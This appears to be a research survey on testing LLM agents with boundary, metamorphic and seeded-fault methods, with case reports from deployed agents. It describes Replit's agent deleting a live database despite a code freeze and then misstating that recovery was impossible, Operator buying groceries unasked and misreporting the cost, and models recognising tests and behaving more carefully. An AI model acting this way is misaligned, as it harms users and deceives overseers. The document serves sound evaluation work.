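AgentEval was tried on the airline, retail, telecom and banking agents of τ³-bench, and its boundary tests found serious faults. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking the customer to confirm. The banking agent read out a card's stored last four digits, expiry date and security code to a user who had just given the wrong ones. The counts of such faults are uncertain, however. An LLM auditor with access to the agents' source code attributed 81 failed runs to real faults, and a manual check confirmed 43 of them.

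They also planted two kinds of fault: prompt bugs, which changed one rule in the agent's policy, and tool bugs, which made a tool return or write wrong data. Averaged over five runs, AgentEval detected 28.0 of 32 prompt bugs and 17.0 of 29 tool bugs. It did worst on tool bugs in the retail domain, detecting 3.4 of 8. There, the agent often worked out the correct value from the rest of the conversation, so the judge passed it. Sometimes the agent noticed the wrong data and transferred the customer to a human, and the judge found the run inconclusive. A judge that sees only the conversation can't detect a tool that silently changes a refund amount, so the researchers planted only faults that could show in the replies.

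These detection rates are probably higher than a developer should expect. The researchers started from tests that had correctly passed and then designed faults relevant to those tests. The rates therefore measure how often a test detects a fault in a rule it checks, without accounting for faults in rules that no test checks.

### How AdaT² generates a test

Lin and colleagues found that one point in AgentEval's graph can combine several boundaries, which leaves the model that writes the tests to guess which one to test and what the agent should do. AdaT² replaces the points with written statements of the agent's rules. It works in five steps:

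1. A language model plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations. Before each one, a planner reads the earlier conversations and chooses what to find out next.
2. A language model reads the agent's replies and writes down the rules they mention. Each statement gives one condition and the behaviour it requires, together with the reply as evidence. A second check removes statements that the reply doesn't support.
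3. For a plain test, a language model receives one statement and writes a test of the side of the boundary that the statement describes.
4. For a transformed test, the model also receives one of 91 instructions, such as "omit one required input". It changes the customer's messages accordingly, or reports that the instruction doesn't apply.
5. A program sends the messages to the agent in a fresh session, and an LLM judge compares the conversation with the test's criteria.

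In one experiment, AdaT² had 126 statements, which form 126 × 91 = 11,466 pairs with the instructions, but it could try at most 400 of them. It first chooses the statement whose text is least similar to those that already have a transformed test. Then it chooses the instruction with the highest score

*q*(θ) × *q*(μ) × 0.5^*m*

Here θ is the probability that the instruction applies, μ is the average reward from its tests, and *m* is the number of earlier attempts with it. The function *q* gives an optimistic estimate, near the top of the plausible range given the results so far. This range is wider for instructions with few attempts, which raises their estimates. The last factor halves an instruction's score after each attempt, which spreads the attempts over different instructions.

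A test earns a reward of 1 if the agent passes it, 0.5 if the verdict is inconclusive and 0 if the agent fails. Lin and colleagues reward passes, even though the method is meant to find faults, because they assume that the agent is usually right, so a failure may well mean that the test is wrong. As a result, an instruction that exposes a real fault also loses reward.

AdaT²'s selection method reduced the number of attempts needed, but learning from earlier attempts contributed little to the reduction. To write 50 transformed tests, AdaT² needed about 52 attempts in the airline domain and 53 in retail, while random selection needed about 75 and 71. A version that never updated its initial estimates needed about 55 and 52, but its airline tests were valid less often. Each figure is an average of three runs.

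### The cabin-class example

The airline agent's policy requires all flights in a reservation to be in the same cabin class. In the first two tests below, the customer has a reservation for two business-class flights that have not departed. The third test uses a hypothetical reservation of the same kind.

| Statement | Instruction | Customer's request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class | None | Change the first flight to economy and keep the second in business | Not allowed |
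| All flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class | Make two related inputs equal | Change both flights to economy | Allowed |
| If the new price is lower, the customer gets the difference back | Approve only part of a proposed change | Propose economy for both flights, then approve the change for the first only | Not allowed |

Making the two cabin classes equal moves the request to the other side of the boundary. An agent that refuses every cabin change would pass the plain test but fail this one.

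The refund statement doesn't mention mixed cabins, but approving only half of the change produces a mixed reservation, so the test checks the cabin-class boundary. The correct answer was available because the reply that supported the refund statement also mentioned the cabin rule.

In the plain test, the tester asks the agent whether the arrangement is allowed and checks only its answer. An agent can pass this test by answering correctly, even if it would still make the forbidden change on request. To catch that fault, the tester has to request the change and then check the reservation.

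### When the same request changes sides

In the cabin-class tests, the customer's words determine the correct answer. For the banking agent, the correct answer also depends on earlier events. If a customer writes "Please raise the daily cash limit on my debit card," the agent may do so only if the customer has given two correct personal details and the card's cash limit has not been raised in the past 24 hours.

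| Before the message | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The customer has given only her date of birth | Ask for a second detail |
| She has given her date of birth and phone number | Raise the limit |
| She has given both details, and the agent raised the limit an hour ago | Refuse |

A boundary search that compares only the messages doesn't work here, because two identical messages are zero distance apart and the quotient that Dobslaw and colleagues compute is then undefined. To use the method, a tester would have to count the earlier conversation and the account's records as part of the input.

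A test must also bring the conversation to the right point before it sends the decisive message. AdaT² sends prepared messages in a fixed order. If the agent asks for an email address, the next prepared message may not answer the question, and the conversation may never reach the intended point. AgentEval's original program adapts each message to the agent's last reply, which helps but makes two runs of the same test harder to compare. With either method, a run that ends before the confirmation step doesn't show whether the agent waits for confirmation, so the verdict should be inconclusive.

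### Results on the unmodified agents

Lin and colleagues compared AdaT² with their own re-implementation of AgentEval, using the same exploratory conversations for both. An LLM auditor read the agents' prompts, tool code and knowledge base. The table counts a test as valid only if it checks a boundary and every behaviour it expects comes from one of those sources. The numbers in brackets are counts of the boundaries that only transformed tests covered.

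| Domain | AdaT²: valid tests | AdaT²: boundaries | AgentEval: valid tests | AgentEval: boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 83.3% of 300 | 75 (13) | 55.6% of 90 | 71 |
| Banking | 81.7% of 300 | 147 (46) | 68.1% of 91 | 82 |
| Retail | 77.2% of 276 | 71 (25) | 66.3% of 83 | 70 |
| Telecom | 62.7% of 300 | 77 (18) | 47.7% of 86 | 64 |

AdaT²'s tests were more often based on a rule the agent actually has. Its lead in coverage is less impressive, because it generated more than three times as many tests but covered only four more boundaries in the airline domain and one more in retail.

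A simpler method, direct generation, gives a language model the exploratory conversations and asks it to write boundary tests, without statements or instructions. With the same number of tests, it covered at least as many boundaries as AdaT²'s plain tests. The statements therefore seem to help mainly with getting the expected behaviour right.

A different auditor could have given quite different percentages of valid tests. On a sample of 60 airline tests, the auditor used agreed with a human expert in 85% of cases, while two other models agreed in 65% and 67%.

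When Lin and colleagues ran the tests on the unmodified agents, 15 runs of valid AdaT² tests ended in a fail verdict. The expert confirmed a fault in 12 of them. Ten of those runs came from transformed tests and two from plain tests, although AdaT² had written similar numbers of each. This suggests that the transformations are worth the effort, but seven of the ten came from the retail agent and may share a cause. The expert was also one of the researchers and knew which method had produced each test.

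AgentEval's 350 tests led to six confirmed failures (1.7%), compared with 12 in 1,176 (1.0%) for AdaT². These counts can't show which method is better at finding faults, because several failures may come from one fault and nobody knows how many faults the agents contain.

### Seeded policy changes

To compare detection directly, Lin and colleagues made eight faulty copies each of the airline and retail agents. In each copy, they rewrote one passage of the policy to require different behaviour. They then ran the valid tests that concerned the changed passage. A test detected the fault if it passed on the original agent and failed on the faulty copy, and the auditor confirmed that the changed passage caused the failure.

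| | AdaT² | AgentEval | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline faults detected | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Airline tests | 300 | 90 | 126 |
| Retail faults detected | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Retail tests | 276 | 83 | 83 |

AdaT² did best in both domains, but the unequal numbers of tests make it hard to tell why. AgentEval had 0, 3 and 1 tests relevant to the three airline faults it missed, while AdaT² had 7, 13 and 13. A random sample of 90 AdaT² tests would contain about 2, 4 and 4 relevant tests on average, so much of the difference comes from AdaT² having more tests. Repeating the comparison with samples of this size would show how many faults AdaT² detects with the same number of tests.

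Chance may also have played a part. Across both domains, AdaT² detected every fault that AgentEval did, plus five more. If the two methods were equally good and five faults were each detected by only one of them, the same method would detect all five about 6% of the time.

AgentEval did far worse in the retail domain than in its original study, where it detected an average of 7.8 of 8 prompt bugs. The original researchers fitted each fault to an existing test, which probably explains much of the gap. Lin and colleagues also used a different judge, ran each test once on each faulty agent and required the auditor to trace the failure to the fault.

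### The four retail faults that every method missed

The faults that all three methods missed concerned four rules:

- identifying a customer by the user ID she gives
- transferring a customer to a human agent
- the reasons the shop accepts for cancelling an order
- exchanging a delivered item only for another option of the same product, such as a different colour

A shortage of relevant tests doesn't seem to fully explain the weaker detection in retail. Across the eight faulty retail agents, AdaT² had 70 runs of tests that concerned a changed passage, and in 42 of them the agent still did what the original policy required. The airline agents did so in 23 of 89 such runs.

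Changing an agent's prompt can leave its behaviour unaffected. If a shop raises the limit in its prompt to $800 but the refund tool still rejects anything over $500, the agent still can't refund $600. The test may also use a request that both versions of the prompt treat the same way. Suppose the new policy adds "I found it cheaper" to the accepted reasons for cancelling. Ordering by mistake was already an accepted reason, so a test that uses it passes under both policies, and only a test with the new reason can reveal the change.

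If some request exposes the fault, the tests missed it. But if the tool's code keeps the fault from ever having an effect, there was nothing to detect, and the score of 4 out of 8 understates how good the tests are. Before counting a seeded fault, a tester should therefore find at least one request that the original and faulty agents handle differently.

### Untested sides and learned mistakes

AdaT² covered both sides of only 17% of its boundaries in the airline domain, 7% in banking, 21% in retail and 9% in telecom. AgentEval's figures were 10%, 23%, 10% and 2%. Tests on only one side of a boundary can't show that the agent treats the two sides differently. If every test of the refund limit uses a total above $500, an agent that sends all customers to a manager passes them all. Lin and colleagues leave generating tests for both sides to future work. A tester who has the written policy can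 add such tests by hand.

AdaT² also learns the expected behaviour from the agent under test. Suppose the refund agent wrongly applies a limit of $450 and tells a customer that it can't refund $480 without a manager. AdaT² would turn this explanation into a statement and write a test that expects a referral at $480. The faulty agent would pass this test, and a corrected agent would fail it. AgentEval has the same weakness, because it treats the prices and other values in the exploratory conversations as correct. Such tests are better at detecting changes after an update than at finding faults that were there from the start. A tester who has the policy can check each statement against it before AdaT² writes any tests.

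The AdaT² study seeded faults only by changing the text of the agent's prompt, so it doesn't show how well the tests would detect a broken tool. AgentEval detected 88% of prompt bugs but only 59% of tool bugs, which suggests that tool bugs are harder to find from the conversation.

Many runs were also inconclusive. On the unmodified agents, the share was 8.7% to 21.9% for AdaT², depending on the domain, and 4.0% to 15.3% for AgentEval. Most of AdaT²'s inconclusive runs came from plain tests on which the judge couldn't reach a verdict. On the faulty airline agents, the share rose to 28% (25 of 89). A developer would have to read these conversations herself or rewrite the tests with clearer criteria.

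### Other experiments with seeded faults

No published experiment appears to compare paraphrase, boundary and metamorphic tests separately on an agent with the same planted faults. Some of AdaT²'s 91 instructions change only the wording of a request, but AdaT² judges each resulting test by its own criteria and doesn't compare the outcome with that of the original wording. Other studies compare ordinary tasks with tests of forbidden actions or unusual requests.

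Kahani and Bagherzadeh studied ten systems in which several agents share the work. In one of them, an agent that answers general questions must not call the tool that changes a passenger's seat. Of the seeded faults, 177 let an agent make a forbidden call like this. Tests modelled on ordinary benchmarks, which check whether agents complete their tasks, detected 50% of these faults. A quick set of developer checks detected 56%, and a random tenth of all possible tests detected 40%.

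These tests mostly gave the agents work they were allowed to do, so they caught a missing prohibition only when an agent happened to break it. The full set of tests, which included a deliberate attempt at every forbidden call, detected all 177 faults, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers counted only faults that the full set could expose. The full set was also much larger, and the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. Still, the low scores of the other tests show why a tester should include requests that the rules forbid.

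*Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2025), an earlier study, planted faults in simpler chatbots built with the Dialogflow and Rasa platforms. Its early results suggest related difficulties, as automatic test generators had trouble with complex dialogues and with deciding whether a response was correct.

Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven faults in the τ²-bench airline agent and compared 50 hand-written tasks with 90 tests that a language model generated from the policy. A fault counted as detected if the average pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. The hand-written tasks detected none of the faults, and the generated tests detected one.

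The average explains much of this poor result. If *b* of the *N* tests pass on the original agent and depend on the part that breaks, the fault can lower the pass rate by at most

*b* / *N*

Of the 50 hand-written tasks, three needed the tool for cancelling reservations and passed when the agent had it. Removing the tool could therefore lower the pass rate by at most six percentage points (3/50), which is below the ten-point threshold. All three tasks failed without the tool, but the other tasks gained a net five passes, so total passes rose from 25 to 27 even though the agent could no longer cancel reservations.

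The fault becomes visible if we count only the seven tasks that need the tool, where passes fell from three to none. Chance still affects the size of that drop. When Yadav ran each of these tasks three more times, the original agent passed only 3 of 21 runs and the faulty agent passed none. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem of averages because one failed test can be enough to detect a fault. But a test can also pass and then fail by chance, so their auditor had to link the failure to the changed rule.

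Yadav also ran a set of 30 generated tests in which everything goes smoothly for the customer, and it detected none of the seven faults. He then drew 20 random sets of the same size that also included edge cases and awkward but honest requests. These detected a fault in six of 140 attempts, and five of the six detections were of the same fault, which made the agent transfer every customer to a human. This is only weak evidence in favour of varied tests, because the mixed sets also covered different rules.

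The measured effect of that same fault depends on what the test checks. On the generated tests, the drop was 22 points in the airline domain and 20 in retail when an LLM judge read the conversations, but only 7 and 0 when the tests checked the end state. An agent that transfers every customer changes no records, so it passes the end-state check whenever it should refuse the customer's request.

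## Case reports from deployed agents

Rabanser and colleagues open their study with three failures outside the laboratory. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, OpenAI's Operator bought groceries without asking, and New York City's chatbot gave businesses unlawful advice. Nobody planted these faults to test the agents, and the people who reported them didn't ask which kind of test would have caught them, so the answers here are inferences from what users described.

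### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from requests in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the rule as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

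The published accounts don't give the request that came just before the deletion. According to SaaStr, the agent issued the destructive commands after some database queries returned nothing. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" is weak evidence, because it produced it afterwards in reply to Lemkin's questions. SaaStr also says the agent could reach live data because the development and public versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

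A boundary test could have exposed the fault. The freeze allows changes only with permission, so the correct response depends on earlier events, as it does with the bank's daily cash limit. On a copy of the database, the tester declares a freeze and asks why a page shows no customers. The agent must leave the database unchanged. In a second run, the tester gives permission for a repair, and the agent should carry it out. The first run probably has to include a query that returns nothing, because otherwise an agent that respects the freeze only when everything works would still pass.

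A good metamorphic test for this fault keeps the freeze in both runs and changes only the query result, from some rows to none. The agent should alter no records in either run, so an agent that deletes data only after an empty result fails the test. A more obvious test requires the same request to lead to different end states with and without the freeze. It could have missed this fault, because an agent that repairs the page when changes are allowed and deletes the database when they are forbidden also produces two different end states.

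If the agent ignored the freeze however it was worded, as it may have done, a paraphrase test would have passed. Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do something, but accounts differ on what he had forbidden. SaaStr connects the warnings with the freeze, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports the remark after describing a database that the agent had filled with fictional people. The Register also quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent broke the freeze again on July 20, seconds after he complained about it.

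None of these tests would have revealed the shared database, because testers run them on a copy. Finding it requires checking which database the agent connects to. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began automatically separating development and live databases, which was its main repair, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze.

### Operator and the eggs

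Soon after OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, The Washington Post, 2025). He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another service, Instacart, and bought a dozen there for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

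It had made two mistakes, since Fowler hadn't asked for a purchase and Operator should have asked before making one. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes the rule from a copy of Operator's instructions that Johann Rehberger had obtained. Operator had to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart. This gives three neighbouring requests for a boundary test:

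| Request | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Find the cheapest dozen eggs | Report the price and order nothing |
| Put the cheapest dozen eggs in my cart | Fill the cart without asking, and order nothing |
| Order the cheapest dozen eggs | Ask before submitting the order |

OpenAI had already tested the rule in the last row before releasing Operator. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, on which Operator had an average recall of 92%, meaning it asked for about 92% of the confirmations it should have. The test had therefore found the same type of fault, and OpenAI judged that confirmations at this rate reduced the risk enough. At a miss rate of 8%, a customer who places ten orders has a 57% chance of at least one going through without confirmation (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The miss rate for purchases alone may have been higher or lower, because the 8%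 is an average over many kinds of action.

Recall also doesn't count unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, so a tester needs the request about the cart too.

Operator would probably have passed a paraphrase test. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator "occasionally" fails to ask for confirmation, which suggests an intermittent fault. If it skips 8% of required confirmations regardless of wording, a test that runs an order request and four paraphrases once each has a 66% chance of missing the fault.

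A metamorphic test could have run the request once with "find" and once with "buy", with a simulated customer approving the purchase in the second run. Only the second run should end with an order, so an agent that buys eggs both times violates the relation. Since Fowler's purchase may have been rare, the tester would have to run the pair many times.

### New York City's chatbot

New York's chatbot, which the city launched in October 2023, answered business owners' questions but didn't carry out tasks, so it wasn't an LLM agent. It also used an older generation of models. But it is the best documented of the three cases for judging a paraphrase test, because journalists both reworded and repeated their questions.

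The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of the news site's March 2024 report, gives two wordings of one question: "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?" and "do I have to accept tenants on rental assistance?" (Section 8 is a federal programme that helps tenants pay rent.) The chatbot answered no to both. In New York City, landlords may not turn tenants away because of the source of their income, except in small buildings where the landlord or their family lives. The Markup found similar errors when it asked questions in other languages.

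The chatbot once told a reporter that landlords did have to accept vouchers. Ten staff members then separately asked it the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer. If the answers were independent, this result is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a chatbot that is right up to 26% of the time.

A paraphrase test on the two published wordings would have passed, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer to both. The chatbot did answer correctly at least once, so the test might have exposed the error by chance if its two answers had differed. A tester who dismissed that difference as noise would have missed the only sign of a serious error.

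Boundary tests would have needed a question from each side of the exception. The chatbot would most likely have given its usual wrong answer, "no", about an ordinary building. The same answer would have been correct for a small building where the landlord lives, so a test of that case alone would have missed the error. A metamorphic relation can connect the two cases by requiring the answer to change when the landlord moves out and the exception no longer applies. A chatbot that always answers "no" violates the relation, though it is simpler to check the answer about the ordinary building directly.

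The reporters next tested a question from a tenant lawyer, who had posted the chatbot's answer about withholding rent when a landlord doesn't make repairs. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes asking the chatbot his exact question twice and getting answers very different from the one he had posted. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system, but without knowing the version, they couldn't tell whether an update or ordinary variation between runs had caused the difference.

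By then the city had added a warning not to use the chatbot's responses as professional advice, but when asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city took it down by February 4, 2026, after the new mayor had called it "functionally unusable".

### Testing after a prompt or model changes

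A team that changes its own prompt or model can avoid the reporters' difficulty by recording which version produced each answer and running the same tests on both versions. OpenAI did this in May 2025, when it moved Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on o3. On the same confirmation test, the new model asked for confirmation 94% of the time, up from 92% for the old one, and it asked in every financial transaction in the set (OpenAI, 2025).

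Two percentage points is a small difference for a test of this size. If each of the 607 tasks was run once and counted equally, the 95% interval would extend from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 5. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the tasks were financial transactions. If the tasks were divided equally among 20 categories, there would be about 30, and 30 confirmations out of 30 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%. OpenAI had also trained the new model on examples of when to confirm, which may have improved its test results more than its behaviour with customers.

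OpenAI tested refusals on both sides of the boundary. The new model refused all the tested requests for illicit activities, up from 97%, and its rate of refusing when it shouldn't fell from 30% to 13%. The drop in wrongful refusals rules out that the model had simply begun to refuse more of everything. OpenAI didn't publish a comparable rate for unnecessary confirmations.

In *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), the software company Red Hat describes how it tests an agent. Its engineers keep a file of fixed requests, each with the tools the agent should call and words the reply should contain. For "Hello", the agent should call no tools. A program sends each request to the running agent eight times, using the real model, and the test passes if the agent chooses the right tools often enough, for example in 85% of runs. Red Hat runs conventional code tests on every proposed change and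 these slower, more expensive tests every night. It advises reviewing the expected results whenever somebody adds a tool, changes a prompt or switches models.

These are recommendations, and Red Hat gives no figures for how many faults the routine finds. Its thresholds are difficult to set with eight runs. An 85% threshold requires at least seven successes. The table shows how often a single request would pass:

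| True success rate | Passes if 85% required | Passes if 75% required |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 96% |
| 70% | 26% | 55% |

At the higher threshold, an agent that is right 90% of the time fails on a given request almost one night in five. With 20 such requests, at least one would fail on 98% of nights. Red Hat expects some false failures and suggests starting 5% to 10% below the target. But at the lower threshold, an agent that has become much worse passes more than half the time. More runs would help with both problems, as would comparing the old and new versions' success rates across all the requests.

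The article doesn't cover paraphrase or metamorphic tests, though the same file could hold some of them. For the refund agent, the expected call would be the refund tool for every paraphrase of a $500.00 request and the transfer to a manager for every paraphrase of a $500.01 request. Metamorphic relations need an extra step that compares two results. When a test fails after an update, the team should change the expected result only if the policy has changed. Changing it for any other reason risks making the new model's mistakes the standard.

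### When a model recognises a test

All of these tests assume that the agent treats test messages the same way it treats real ones. A model may detect a test from details such as a customer called Test User, a mock-up of the shop's website or an order for exactly $500.00, and behave more carefully than usual. It would then be careful with every input in all three kinds of test, so the agent could pass them all and still break the rules with real customers.

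Models can recognise tests to some extent. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. Newer models may do better. Because the models were asked, the experiment doesn't establish that they notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice.

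A tester can look for such an effect with an invariance relation. She replaces "Test User" with an ordinary name, or $500.00 with $483.17 where both amounts should lead to a refund, and checks whether the agent follows the rules equally often. This tests only the cues she thinks of. She can also compare test results with records of real use, such as the share of purchases that followed a confirmation. OpenAI warns in its system card that even a perfect test score doesn't guarantee the same performance in use.

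### Missing rates and hindsight

The three cases show that these faults can occur, but not how often. Fowler described one unwanted purchase, and nobody has published the number of shopping tasks that Operator completed correctly in the same weeks. New York's spokesperson told The Markup that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, but didn't say how many it had misled. Newspapers also have little reason to report tasks that agents complete correctly.

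Replit's testers could have anticipated only the general type of rule, because Lemkin set the freeze himself during his project. Testing a freeze followed by an empty query looks obvious now because the deletion is known. Only OpenAI wrote its test beforehand, with a confirmation test that predates Fowler's egg purchase. A fairer trial would give testers the rules without the incident, then count how many of the tests they write catch the fault.
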